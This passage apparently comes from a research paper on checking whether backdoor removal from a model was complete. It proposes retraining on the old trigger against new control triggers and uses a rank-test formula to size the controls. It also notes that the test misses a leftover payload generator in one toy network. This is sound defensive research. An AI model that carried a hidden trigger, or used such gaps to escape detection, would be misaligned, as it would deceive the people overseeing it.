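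An arbitrary trigger is more like an invented fact, because nothing else in the training data links it to the payload. New triggers could then serve as controls, like the facts the model was never taught. The tester would retrain the model separately on the old trigger and on several comparable new ones, starting from the same purified weights and using the old payload each time, and check whether the model learns the old trigger fastest.

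Yang and Yeung's formula gives the number of new triggers needed. To test $K$ models at significance level $\alpha$ with $m$ old items and $n$ new ones, their rank test requires

$$\binom{m+n}{m}\ge\frac{K}{\alpha}$$

With one old trigger, this becomes $n+1\ge K/\alpha$. A tester with one purified model and a 5% significance level needs 19 new triggers, because the old trigger would then be the fastest to relearn by chance one time in 20. A tester choosing among 20 purified models would need 399 new triggers. The test would find the leftover detector in the readout-cut toy network, where the old trigger takes two steps to relearn and a new one takes six. It would miss the leftover payload generator in the detector-cut network, where both take one step, because only comparison with a reference model would show that one step is unusually fast.
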